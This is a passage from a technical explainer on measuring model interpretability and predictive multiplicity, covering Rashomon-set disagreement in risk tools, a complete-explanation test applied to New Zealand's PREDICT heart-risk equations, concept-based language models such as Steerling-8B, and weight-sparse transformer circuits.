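| No | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Yes | No | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Any two of these models disagree about 50 applicants, so discrepancy is 50%. The answer for every applicant depends on the choice of model, so ambiguity is 100%. Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so greater accuracy lowers the maximum possible discrepancy. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% among linear models at most 1% less accurate than the best.

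Those models minimise the number of errors, which is not a convex loss. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, studied logistic regression, whose loss is convex. For each person, they retrained the model under the condition that this person's risk be at least, or at most, a given value, and checked whether the loss stayed within the margin. They then counted changes in predicted risk of 20 percentage points or more, with a margin of 1%:

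| Dataset | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

Almost every apnoea patient's risk could change by that much under some near-optimal model, but no single model changed the risk that much for more than 1.2% of patients. Ambiguity takes the worst case separately for each person, so on its own it can make a model look more arbitrary than replacing it with any single alternative would. Ambiguity can also vary between groups. In the rearrest data, it was 98% for Hispanic defendants, 49% for white defendants and 39% for African American defendants.

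Convex training did not prevent these disagreements, but it made them easier to measure, because a computer can reliably find the lowest loss for each constrained retraining. But Marx and colleagues warn that the models with near-optimal convex loss may not be the ones with near-optimal accuracy, so a tester who substitutes one set for the other could overstate or understate the disagreement.

Models disagreed less in a more recent case. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. From data on more than 17,500 releases, they built 78 points-based models within 1% of the best they had found. For 1,881 people released in 2019, two models picked at random gave a person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. The coefficients still varied widely, so which factors mattered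 depended on the model, even though the predictions were mostly the same.

For the remaining 30% or so, the prediction depended on which model the prison service chose. The full near-optimal set could contain more disagreement, because the search kept at most ten models from each of its ten starting points, and only models with similar differences in error rates between groups. It also required that no adverse factor lower the score. Singh and Castillo think these restrictions may have contributed to the high agreement.

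Counting near-optimal models is a poor substitute for measuring how much they disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a larger set did not necessarily have higher ambiguity. A tester also does not always have to list the whole set, which takes a lot of computation even for small trees. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small, varied set could closely approximate the ambiguity of roughly two million trees.

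### Retraining on resampled data

Retraining provides a graded test for any model. The tester draws a new dataset of the same size by picking people at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and trains the model again by the same procedure. After perhaps 100 rounds, the tester can report how often each coefficient's sign and each person's decision stayed the same.

A related measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two models trained on samples of equal size make the same prediction for a person. If 90 of 100 retrained models approve an applicant, 900 of the 4,950 pairs differ, which gives a self-consistency of 0.82. A 50–50 split gives about 0.5, the lowest possible value.

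*Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) resamples the outcomes instead of the people. If someone had a 20% risk of default, the data record only whether they defaulted. The method trains a model, uses its predicted risks to draw a new outcome for everyone, retrains, and repeats. The variance of a person's predicted risk across the rounds is that person's "regret". It tends to be higher for people whose risk is near 50% and for people who resemble few others in the data.

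The true risks are unknown, so the method has to rely on the predictions of the model it is testing. George and colleagues point out that a model that predicts only 0 or 1 will generate the same outcomes every time and get a regret of zero. Logistic regression without a penalty comes close to this on separable data, so it would look extremely stable on data where its training problem has no solution.

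Retraining measures how much a model depends on the particular sample, which is different from the spread of the near-optimal set. With a ridge penalty, the duplicated debt columns get equal weights in every round, although weights of (4, −2) would do almost as well. A stable model can also mislead readers. In the invented flu data, the model that left out age gave vaccination a misleading coefficient of +0.28, with a standard error of about 0.10, so the coefficient would stay positive in roughly 998 of 1,000 rounds. A model that gives everyone the average risk would be even more stable, so a tester should report accuracy alongside stability.

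To turn the measure into a pass-or-fail test, a lender could require that at least 95% of applicants get the same decision from nine in ten retrained models. The lender would have to justify both figures and decide whether to choose λ afresh in each round. The result is easiest to interpret when training has a unique solution, because any difference between rounds must then come from the data. For a neural network, the tester would also have to retrain repeatedly on the same data to measure how much of the variation comes from random starting weights.

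## The PREDICT heart-risk model: a yes-or-no test based on complete explanation

Retraining shows whether a coefficient is stable, but someone still has to explain what it does. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test that a model passes if someone can explain all of it in claims that an audience can understand and check. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they object to relying on intuition, because nobody can audit it. Their main example is PREDICT, which doctors in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease.

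### Pieces, claims and evidence

The first step is to draw the model as a graph. Each input, calculation and output is a node, and arrows show which results feed into which calculations. An annotation consists of a piece of the graph, a claim about what the piece does, and evidence for the claim. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the piece and observing how the output changes. This evidence concerns only the model's behaviour, so a fully explained model can still represent the world inaccurately.

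Leaf annotations explain single pieces. If one piece computes the effect of age and another the effect of blood pressure, a reader still doesn't know whether the model adds the two or multiplies them. Composition annotations supply this information. Merry and colleagues call a model inherently explainable, their term for transparent, if there is an explanation that meets four conditions:

1. Every leaf annotation is valid.
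2. The leaf annotations cover every node, which is called structural coverage.
3. The composition annotations cover every combination of pieces, which is called compositional coverage.
4. The top annotation covers the whole model, from inputs to output.

A linear regression with five inputs has six nodes and five arrows. Each input has a leaf annotation containing a claim about how much it contributes per unit, with its coefficient as evidence. One composition annotation describes the output as the sum of the five contributions and a constant. With these annotations, the regression passes the test.

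The paper calls a model explainable if a complete explanation of it exists, and explained if someone has produced and verified that explanation. It measures progress towards an explained model by the share of nodes and the share of combinations covered so far. The team cautions against relying on these percentages, because nobody knows in advance which part of a model is most important to explain.

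### Ten thousand explained coefficients

A regression with 10,000 inputs gets 10,000 leaf annotations, all of them true, so structural coverage is complete. One could claim in a single composition annotation that the 10,000 effects add up. Merry and colleagues accept that this claim is formally valid but call it "explanatorily vacuous", because it only repeats that the model is linear. A better explanation would explain meaningful groups of inputs, such as demographics and laboratory results, before combining them. Merry and colleagues conclude that compositional coverage fails if no such groups exist.

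That conclusion doesn't follow from the four conditions, because the single claim meets them. The claim fails only under a separate definition in the paper, which requires an explanation to be understandable to its audience and serve its purpose. So one passage calls the large regression explainable in theory, while the discussion says that extremely large regressions are not inherently explainable.

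*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, requires an explanation to be faithful to the model's computation, legible to people and valid beyond a few examples, and argues that any two without the third are not enough. The claim about 10,000 effects is faithful and holds for every input, but the list of coefficients behind it is too long for anyone to take in.

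The clause on the audience also sets no cut-off for the number of inputs. A model with five inputs passes and one with 10,000 probably fails, but whether one with 50 or 400 passes depends on what its creator can persuade an audience to accept. In a large decision tree, each path receives a leaf annotation, and the composition annotation is that exactly one path applies to any input. This is true whether the tree has five leaves or 10,000, and it tells a reader just as little about the whole, but the paper does not raise this objection to trees.

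### A dense network and a loophole

The paper's example of a model that fails is a small neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 connections. To explain the network in pieces, someone would have to find sets of connections whose function can be described. There are 2³³⁶ possible sets, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹, and the uniform wiring doesn't show which ones to examine. A sparse network's few connections would divide it into natural pieces.

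The size of that number proves little. A regression with 336 inputs has just as many sets of connections, and nobody needs to search them. 100 numbers can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, yet a computer sorts them almost instantly. The argument therefore depends on the missing boundaries, which make good pieces hard to find but don't show that none exist.

The four conditions also don't require small pieces, so someone could annotate the whole network as a single piece. Under the rule in the paper's worked examples, a node counts as covered when all the arrows leaving it are annotated. One annotation that contains every arrow therefore covers every node, and there are no other pieces to combine it with.

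Suppose the claim is that predicted risk never falls when blood pressure rises, and the evidence is a test on a million inputs. The claim is easy to understand, and the paper accepts sampling as evidence. This example meets all four conditions, although nobody has explained what the network does with its other three inputs. The paper says that leaf annotations explain "primitive" pieces, which might rule this out, but it doesn't define the word. The paper also allows a node to compute any function, so someone could draw the entire network as one node with four inputs.

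To close this gap, the test could also require that a second person be able to recompute the model's output from the annotations alone, within a stated margin. The claim about blood pressure would fail this test. The 10,000-input regression would pass, as would an annotation that only listed all the network's weights, so a tester would still need to find out whether people understand the result.

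### Passing a model and failing one

Merry and colleagues describe their criterion as sufficient for explainability but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet it may still be explainable. But their formal definition uses "iff" (if and only if), which makes the criterion necessary as well, and they propose that regulators reject a model that doesn't meet it or limit the model to research.

Even under the stricter definition, a regulator could hardly ever show that a model fails. A model passes if a complete explanation of it exists, and a poor explanation doesn't prove that there is no good one. The regulator can still reject the explanation a company has submitted. This may be a sensible rule, since the paper puts the burden of proof on the model's creator, but it tests whether the model has been explained rather than whether it is explainable.

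### The PREDICT equations

Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues (2018), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients*, derived the model from 401,752 New Zealanders aged 30 to 74 with no previous cardiovascular disease. General practitioners and nurses assessed them between 2002 and 2015. Over an average follow-up of 4.2 years, 15,386 of them (4%) had an event such as a heart attack or stroke.

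PREDICT consists of two Cox models, one for women and one for men. A Cox model predicts the hazard, which is the rate at which events occur among people who have not had one yet. The hazard equals a baseline rate multiplied by exp(η), where η is a weighted sum of the inputs. The exponential of a coefficient is a hazard ratio, which works like an odds ratio but multiplies the hazard. The five-year risk is

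risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η)

Here S₀ is the probability that someone with η = 0 goes five years without an event. It is 0.9832 for women and 0.9748 for men.

The model has 12 predictors. Ethnicity and smoking each need several coefficients, so the predictors have 16 coefficients between them. Three more cover the interactions of age with diabetes, age with blood pressure, and blood-pressure drugs with blood pressure. Merry and colleagues write 12 leaf annotations, one per predictor, and four composition annotations that group them. In one overall annotation, they explain that the groups add up to η and how η becomes a risk.

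The original study works through an example: a European woman of 55 with diabetes who used to smoke and takes blood-pressure drugs. Her systolic blood pressure is 135, her cholesterol ratio is 5, and she lives in an area of middling deprivation. Her terms fall into the four groups like this:

| Group | Leaf annotations | Contribution to η |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, ethnicity, deprivation, family history | −0.085 |
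| Biomarkers | Systolic blood pressure, cholesterol ratio | 0.215 |
| Behaviour and other conditions | Smoking, diabetes, atrial fibrillation | 0.658 |
| Treatment | Drugs for blood pressure, for lipids and against clotting | 0.340 |
| Total | | 1.128 |

The exponential of 1.128 is 3.09, so her risk is 1 − 0.9832^3.09, or 5.1%.

The annotation for age has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
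| Piece of the graph | The age input, the subtraction of the average age, the coefficient, and the link to η |
| Claim | Each additional year raises five-year risk by about 7–8% in relative terms, and diabetes and blood pressure modify this effect |
| Evidence | The contribution to η is the coefficient × (age − average age). For women the coefficient is 0.0756, a hazard ratio of 1.078. For men it is 0.0676, a hazard ratio of 1.070 |
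| Notes | Age alone gives a C-statistic of 0.69 (the counterpart of AUC for Cox models). Without age, the model's R², a measure of explained variation, falls from 0.30 to 0.08 |

The evidence supports the first half of the claim, but the second half depends on interaction terms that belong to the annotations for diabetes and blood pressure. For a woman with diabetes and average blood pressure, the coefficients sum to 0.0756 − 0.0223 = 0.0533, so an extra year raises the hazard by 5.5%. If her systolic pressure is 180, the increase is 3.1%. To find the effect of age for a particular patient, a reader has to consult three annotations, much as a reader of an additive model has to combine a curve with its heat maps.

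### Errors in the published annotations

The team says that it manually reviewed every claim. Several are nevertheless inconsistent with the model's coefficients:

| Claim in the annotations | Result from the coefficients |
|---|---|
| Former smokers have 15–25% higher risk | 9% for women, 8% for men |
| At age 40, diabetes has a hazard ratio of 2.04 for women and 1.98 for men | 2.47 and 2.22 |
| At age 70, the ratios are 1.43 and 1.48 | 1.27 and 1.21 |
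| Moving from the least to the most deprived fifth of areas raises risk by about 40% | 54% for women, 37% for men |

The interaction between blood-pressure drugs and blood pressure causes a different problem. It appears in the annotations for both, so the overall annotation, which adds the groups together, counts it twice. This changes the example patient's risk only slightly, to 4.98% from the model's 5.11%. If her systolic pressure were 180, the annotations would give 6.3% instead of the model's 7.8%.

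The first condition requires every leaf annotation to be valid, so the published explanation fails the test it was meant to pass. That doesn't make PREDICT unexplainable, because someone could correct all these errors in an afternoon, and the corrected version would very probably pass.

One strength of the annotation format is that each claim appears beside its evidence, so a reader with a calculator can find the errors. For example, the claim about former smokers appears directly above hazard ratios of 1.09 and 1.08. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that the outputs of explanation methods should be testable if they are to support scientific understanding.

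Some of the annotation's claims go beyond what the coefficients can establish. People on blood-pressure drugs have a hazard 34–40% higher than other patients with the same values for the other inputs. The annotation attributes this to doctors prescribing the drugs to people who were already at high risk. This explanation is plausible, and it is useful because it warns readers not to conclude that the drugs are harmful. But it is a claim about patients, and the annotation's only evidence for it is the formula.

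*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes one way to detect such mismatches. Its pilot study examined 186 claims from 50 papers, mostly about the inner workings of neural networks. It compared the claims with the methods behind them by placing both on Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to statements about what would have happened otherwise. A regulator could similarly require that no annotation make a stronger kind of claim than its evidence supports.

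### Who has to accept the explanation

An annotation is valid if its evidence comes from a method that the intended audience accepts as adequate. Validity is still not a matter of opinion, because the claim about former smokers is false even if everyone in the audience accepts the exponential of a coefficient as evidence. But the audience does decide how much evidence is enough, so two regulators could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one accepts a million sampled inputs and the other insists on a derivation.

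The audience also decides whether a claim is understandable, and here the criterion has the least to offer. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, criticises work that extracts "human-understandable concepts" from models without defining a concept. The definition of an annotation has a similar gap, since it requires a "human-comprehensible" claim without saying how to test for one. (Definitions proposed for language models that rest on agreement between user and model raise a related problem.)

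Merry and colleagues wrote the PREDICT annotations for academics with experience of predictive models. According to Health New Zealand, the country's public health agency, a GP or practice nurse typically discusses the risk estimate with the patient. The team ran no study with academics, clinicians or patients. It checked its own explanation, and one member of the team, Warren, also co-wrote the original PREDICT study.

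The paper responds to most of these objections. It compares verification to peer review, in which each field sets its own standards and applies them consistently. It also argues that readers are verifiers too, and that their acceptance of the case study is evidence that the framework works. The team denies that this argument is circular. Even if it isn't, acceptance is weak evidence, because a reader can accept an explanation without redoing the arithmetic. An experimenter could instead give GPs the annotations and ask them how much a patient's risk would change if she were five years older or had stopped smoking.

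The team also concedes that the framework does not measure whether an explanation is useful, and that annotations take time to write and check. Perplexity, an AI search tool, produced the first draft after about two minutes of prompting and 15 minutes of processing, and the team spent roughly two hours refining it. The paper has an unfilled placeholder where it should give the duration of the final check. The team considers AI drafts legitimate because the criterion concerns only whether people can verify the result, so the final check is the most important step.

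As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a response to the criterion, so it is unknown whether other groups could apply it and reach the same verdicts.

### Which version of the model

The paper's explanation applies only to the equations it covers, which are not the ones New Zealand now prescribes. Merry and colleagues cite the Ministry of Health's *HISO 10071:2019 CVD Risk Assessment Data Standard* (2019) as implementing PREDICT. But the equations in that standard include body mass index, which the annotated model lacks, and their other coefficients differ. For men, the diabetes coefficient is 0.41 instead of 0.56. Health New Zealand's *HISO 10071:2025 Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment Data Standard* (2025) keeps those coefficients and notes that the equation for the general population differs from the published one.

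With the standard's equation, the example patient has a risk of 5.0% if her weight is normal and 6.8% if her body mass index is 40 or more. The annotated model gives 5.1% in both cases. Under the standard, any change to an equation creates a new version, so someone would have to revise and recheck the annotations each time.

Publishing the formula, even without annotations, was enough to let others adapt it. When Australia chose a new risk equation, PREDICT was the only candidate whose measures of ethnicity and deprivation could be directly modified to suit the country, according to *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia*.

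## Language models built to be interpretable: two proposed measures

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People can read its input and output, but not the weights in between. A model with eight billion parameters performs about eight billion multiplications per token. Such a model is not simulatable, because a person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need about 2,500 years to work out a single token.

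Some developers train language models under constraints meant to make them interpretable, and researchers have proposed two kinds of measure for these models. The first is agreement between the model and a user who reasons from the same facts. The second is the size of the part of the network that a given task needs.

### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function interpretable to a user if two routes lead to the same answer. On one route, the function m computes an output, which someone translates into the user's terms. On the other, someone translates the input into the user's terms, and the user works out the answer. If τ is the translation and h is the user's reasoning, the condition is

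τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

They call this property inference equivariance. In their example, an unknown function receives two numbers about a picture of a zero or a one. The translation maps X₁ to "is a one", X₂ to "is red" and the output Y to "is even".

| Picture | X₁, X₂ | Y | Y in the user's terms | Inputs in the user's terms | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0, 1 | 1 | Even | Not a one, red | Even |
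| Zero in another colour | 0, 0 | 1 | Even | Not a one, not red | Even |
| One in another colour | 1, 0 | 0 | Not even | A one, not red | Not even |

The two routes agree in every row, but the table has no row for a red 1. The rows therefore fit both a function that outputs 0 for every 1 and a function that outputs 0 only for 1s that aren't red. The second function doesn't meet the definition, because it would classify a red 1 as even.

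A full check must therefore cover every possible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with input size. An image of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A toy language model with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens that reads 256 tokens at a time has about 10⁸⁴⁵ possible inputs.

Barbiero and colleagues also conclude that interpretability comes in degrees, since the routes may give the same result for some inputs and not for others. The function that is wrong about red ones matches the user on three of four combinations. Whether that makes it 75% interpretable depends on how often red ones occur.

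They conclude that any function can qualify, because some translation and some user will always make the routes agree. For example, if the user is a computer running a copy of a language model, it agrees with the model on every input. The informal definition they set out to formalise required a user to predict a method's results "correctly and efficiently", but the equation has no term for effort.

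The definition also doesn't specify what the user is reasoning about. If users apply their own knowledge, as they do with even numbers in the digit example, the pneumonia model would not be interpretable to a doctor, because its predictions about asthma contradict the doctor's knowledge. Yet researchers found that problem by reading the model. If h is instead the user's prediction of the model's output, this difficulty goes away, but the definition then amounts to simulatability without a time limit.

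### Checking concepts instead of pixels

Barbiero and colleagues shorten the check by replacing the raw inputs with a smaller set of concepts that keep all the information relevant to the answer. For a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, a tester would compare the model and the user on the concepts "one", "red" and "even". The result would hold for every picture with the same concept values.

The saving depends on the number of concepts. The 112 yes-or-no concepts in the bird dataset have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, more than the 100-pixel picture has. The paper proposes building the function from small steps. Eleven yes-or-no concepts have 2,048 combinations, but if ten steps combine them two at a time, a tester has to check only 40 rows. But every intermediate result must then also be a concept the user recognises.

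Agreement between the two routes doesn't show that each concept score means what its name suggests. Suppose a model labels every zero "one" and every one "zero". If the translation swaps the labels back, the two routes agree everywhere, even though both labels are wrong. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require a separate step that ties the labels to the user's meanings, for instance by training on examples that people have labelled.

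### Three premises and their measures

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn these ideas into measures that a computer can calculate. They begin with a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of scoring objects on each one, and limited time. They derive three constraints from three premises about what this user needs. A model that meets a constraint scores zero on the corresponding measure.

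| Premise | Constraint | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model and user mean the same thing by each concept | If the user judges one apple rounder than another, the model must give it a higher score for "round" | Share of pairs that the model ranks the wrong way |
| The output depends only on the concepts | A change that leaves every concept score the same must leave the output the same | Share of the output's directions of change that fall outside those of the concepts |
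| The user can reason about how the concepts combine | The formula must belong to a class the user can handle, such as linear functions | Departure from that class, such as curvature |

The first measure depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose a user scores three apples 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for roundness. A model that scores them 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1 is never off by more than 0.1, but it ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. A model that scores them 10, 20 and 30 ranks every pair correctly, even though its scores are far from the user's. In a test on artificial data, the network that Barbiero and colleagues trained to match people's scores had the lowest average error but ranked the most pairs wrongly.

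The second measure is

violation = 1 − ‖QcᵀQf‖² / k

Here Qc contains perpendicular unit vectors that span the changes affecting the concepts, Qf contains the same for the output, and k is the number of vectors in Qf. For one concept and one output, the violation is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between their directions. Suppose a network describes an object by two numbers, z₁ and z₂, its only concept is z₁, and its output is z₁ + z₂. The output rises fastest at 45 degrees to the concept's direction, so the violation is 1 − cos² 45° = 0.5.

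If the network stores z₂ in units ten times as large, the output becomes z₁ + 10z₂ and the violation rises to 1 − 1/101 = 0.99, although no prediction has changed. Only a score of zero is unaffected by the choice of units, because an output that depends on the concepts alone always scores zero. The measure is therefore better for testing whether there is a violation than for measuring its size.

The third measure checks the form of the combination but not its length. A weighted sum of 10,000 concepts has no curvature, so it scores as well as a sum of two. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, but a modeller would need a separate size limit to exclude such a rule. None of the three measures detects leakage, because a leaking score can still rank every case correctly.

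Developers can penalise violations during training or build the constraints into the network's structure. In the team's small artificial tests, constraints encouraged by a penalty held only approximately and only near the training data, while those built into the structure held everywhere.

### The trade-off with accuracy

*The Standard Interpretable Model* claims that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Its own mathematics seems to suggest the opposite, because a model that satisfies the second premise cannot use information that its concepts leave out.

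The proposed solution is to add a residual, a second component that can use everything in the text:

output = F(concepts) + r(text)

Barbiero and colleagues set two requirements. The first, isolation, is that the residual must not influence how F is trained, so that switching the residual off leaves exactly the model that training on concepts alone would have produced. The second, consistency, is that changing a concept must shift the full output by the same amount as it shifts F.

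Suppose an apple detector adds 2 points for each unit of roundness, and the residual adds 3 points for smooth skin. One more unit of roundness adds 2 points with or without the residual, so the detector is consistent. But two equally round objects get different scores if only one has smooth skin. The sum therefore violates the second premise, although F satisfies it on its own.

So the claim holds for a weaker requirement than the one the paper starts from. Under the weaker requirement, a model must contain a separable, readable part and respond to concepts as that part does, and it can do this while being as accurate as any other model. A model whose output must depend only on the concepts can't match that accuracy unless the concepts contain everything relevant. The weaker requirement also sets no minimum for how much F must contribute to the output, so a detector whose F always output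 zero would be both isolated and consistent.

### Small language models trained on children's stories

Barbiero and colleagues trained an ordinary language model and four concept-based ones on a collection of simple stories. They called their own design ICRM. All five models had a four-layer network, a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and a context window of 256 tokens. The concept-based models also had 623 concepts. The team compared the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next.

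| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.21 million | Lowest | – |
| Concepts only | 4.92 million | More than ten times the ordinary model's | Full effect, the standard for the others |
| Unconstrained residual | 9.78 million | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third |
| Similar to Steerling, a commercial design | 6.07 million | Within a small factor | Weakest of the four |
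| ICRM, with an isolated residual | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four | About two thirds |

A tenfold perplexity means the concepts-only model typically gave the correct token less than a tenth of the probability that the ordinary model did. ICRM's perplexity was in the same range with its residual switched off. On its own, the readable part is therefore a much worse language model, and the residual supplies most of the fluency. The paper's results section says only that residuals close most of the gap with ordinary models, although its abstract says the new models "match" them. ICRM also has 43% more parameters than the ordinary model.

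The results for control are better. Changing a concept in ICRM had about twice the effect it had with an unconstrained residual, and the effect was the same whether the residual was on or off. Switching on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the tokens associated with that group.

All four concept-based models receive credit for the third premise because they use a linear map from concepts to tokens. With 623 concepts and 2,000 tokens, this map has about 1.2 million coefficients. To check a single token's score, a person would have to calculate and add 623 products.

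The team tested the first premise by comparing concept scores with labels from an automatic pipeline, so the scores match a program's labels but not necessarily a person's. This matters because automatic judgments can be unreliable. When the team asked three models that process images and text which of two pictures was redder, all three often got the order wrong, and two sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped sides.

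### What could prove the claims wrong

Barbiero and colleagues list three ways to refute a claim about interpretability. The first is to show mathematically that a model breaks a constraint. The second is to build a constrained model that does a task such models were claimed to be unable to do. The third is to run a user study showing that people do not correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, or cannot change it as they intend.

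They conclude that once someone has fixed the premises, how interpretable a model is becomes a formal property that can be measured without a user study. Users matter when someone chooses the premises or decides how to present the results. This division is useful because two testers with the same premises and data should get the same score.

But it takes experiments to find out whether a premise describes real users. The third premise can count linear functions as tractable, yet in the apartment-price experiments, people who saw eight coefficients predicted a linear model's output less accurately than people who saw none. *The Standard Interpretable Model* reports no study with users.

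How well a model rates also depends on the premises. The paper's comparison of methods marks logistic regression and decision trees as failing all three, because those methods assume that their inputs already match the user's concepts and do nothing to ensure it. A regression on age and blood pressure would satisfy the premises if we accepted that assumption.

### Steerling-8B

The largest concept-based language model is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the company trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with extra code and mathematics. Its average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, each of which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison is evidence of how the design affects performance, but not of whether anyone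 can read the model. To assess interpretability, the paper defines its own metrics and describes ways to trace and steer the model's outputs.

Barbiero and colleagues tested Steerling-8B from outside, using their second measure. The model has about 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs trained on labels and about 101,000 that it did not. The violation fell as the team included more of the most active labelled concepts, and dropped below 0.1 at around 500 concepts. For another language model, Qwen2.5, the violation stayed above 0.8 when the team tested whether its answers depended on its written reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore look like an explanation without determining the answer.

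Steerling's low score needs careful interpretation because the team left the unlabelled concepts out of the calculation, so the score doesn't show how much those concepts contribute. The team also measured an internal state of the network instead of its output, since the two differ only by a linear map.

Five hundred concepts per prediction is still too many for a person to inspect, as the team says. When they kept only the 16 most active concepts, the violation fell to zero, but the predictions got worse. For fewer than 16 concepts, the team reports the square root of the value their published formula gives, so a tester who applied the formula to the same model would get lower numbers.

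### Counting connections in a sparse network

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero, another approach, but one that doesn't start from a list of concepts. Most language models are networks called transformers, and in an ordinary, dense transformer nearly every weight is non-zero. After each training step, the team set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, and they gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

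They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it, called a circuit. It did this in three steps:

1. It selects some nodes, such as individual neurons, to keep.
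2. It freezes every other node at its average value over the training data, so that the node no longer responds to the input.
3. It adjusts the selection to make the circuit as small as possible while keeping the average loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The measure is the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. Like the number of questions on one path through a decision tree, it covers only part of the model, in this case the part that a task needs. When a sparse model and a dense one performed equally well on the training data, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

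The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. That value determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

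### Evidence beyond the count

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they also chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about a day on each. One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far.

That mechanism implies that the model can mistake long nested lists for plain ones. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After ten tokens, a plain list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold between those values separates them. If the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, below the threshold, and the model would classify it as plain. When the researchers tested long lists, the complete model and dense models of similar ability all made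 this mistake.

This is stronger evidence than a small count, because the researchers used the circuit to predict behaviour they had not yet seen. But it is evidence only about what specialists can do with one circuit in a day. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which play no part in the explanation. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

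Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The team has not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and thinks they will probably never match the most capable models. Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its ability and its circuits, but making the weights sparser in a model of fixed size reduced its ability.

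To try to avoid this drawback, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that convert between their internal values. Altering the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed which mark the dense model was more likely to produce. If the approach works more widely, the sparse model will serve as a post-hoc explanation of the dense one.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

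Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with small models trained on stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, the advantage was smaller, and one sparse model had no advantage. The circuits also looked readable, but several tests suggested that they did not show what the full model was doing.

The search can assemble a mechanism that the model never used. In one test, the circuit had to continue a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". No model would have learnt this from stories, but the algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about ten nodes.

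Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. In those sentences, a model can choose the right pronoun by either of two rules. It can match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of these same-gender sentences right, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 produced an accurate enough circuit, and many of those circuits followed the second rule and got the same-gender sentences wrong.

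Drori blames the search algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. His search also differed from OpenAI's because it set unused nodes to zero instead of to their average. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for choosing a pronoun. This illustrates the risk of using size as the target. A commenter on the post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which unused nodes to switch off to try to make the circuit fail.

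### Explaining single weights

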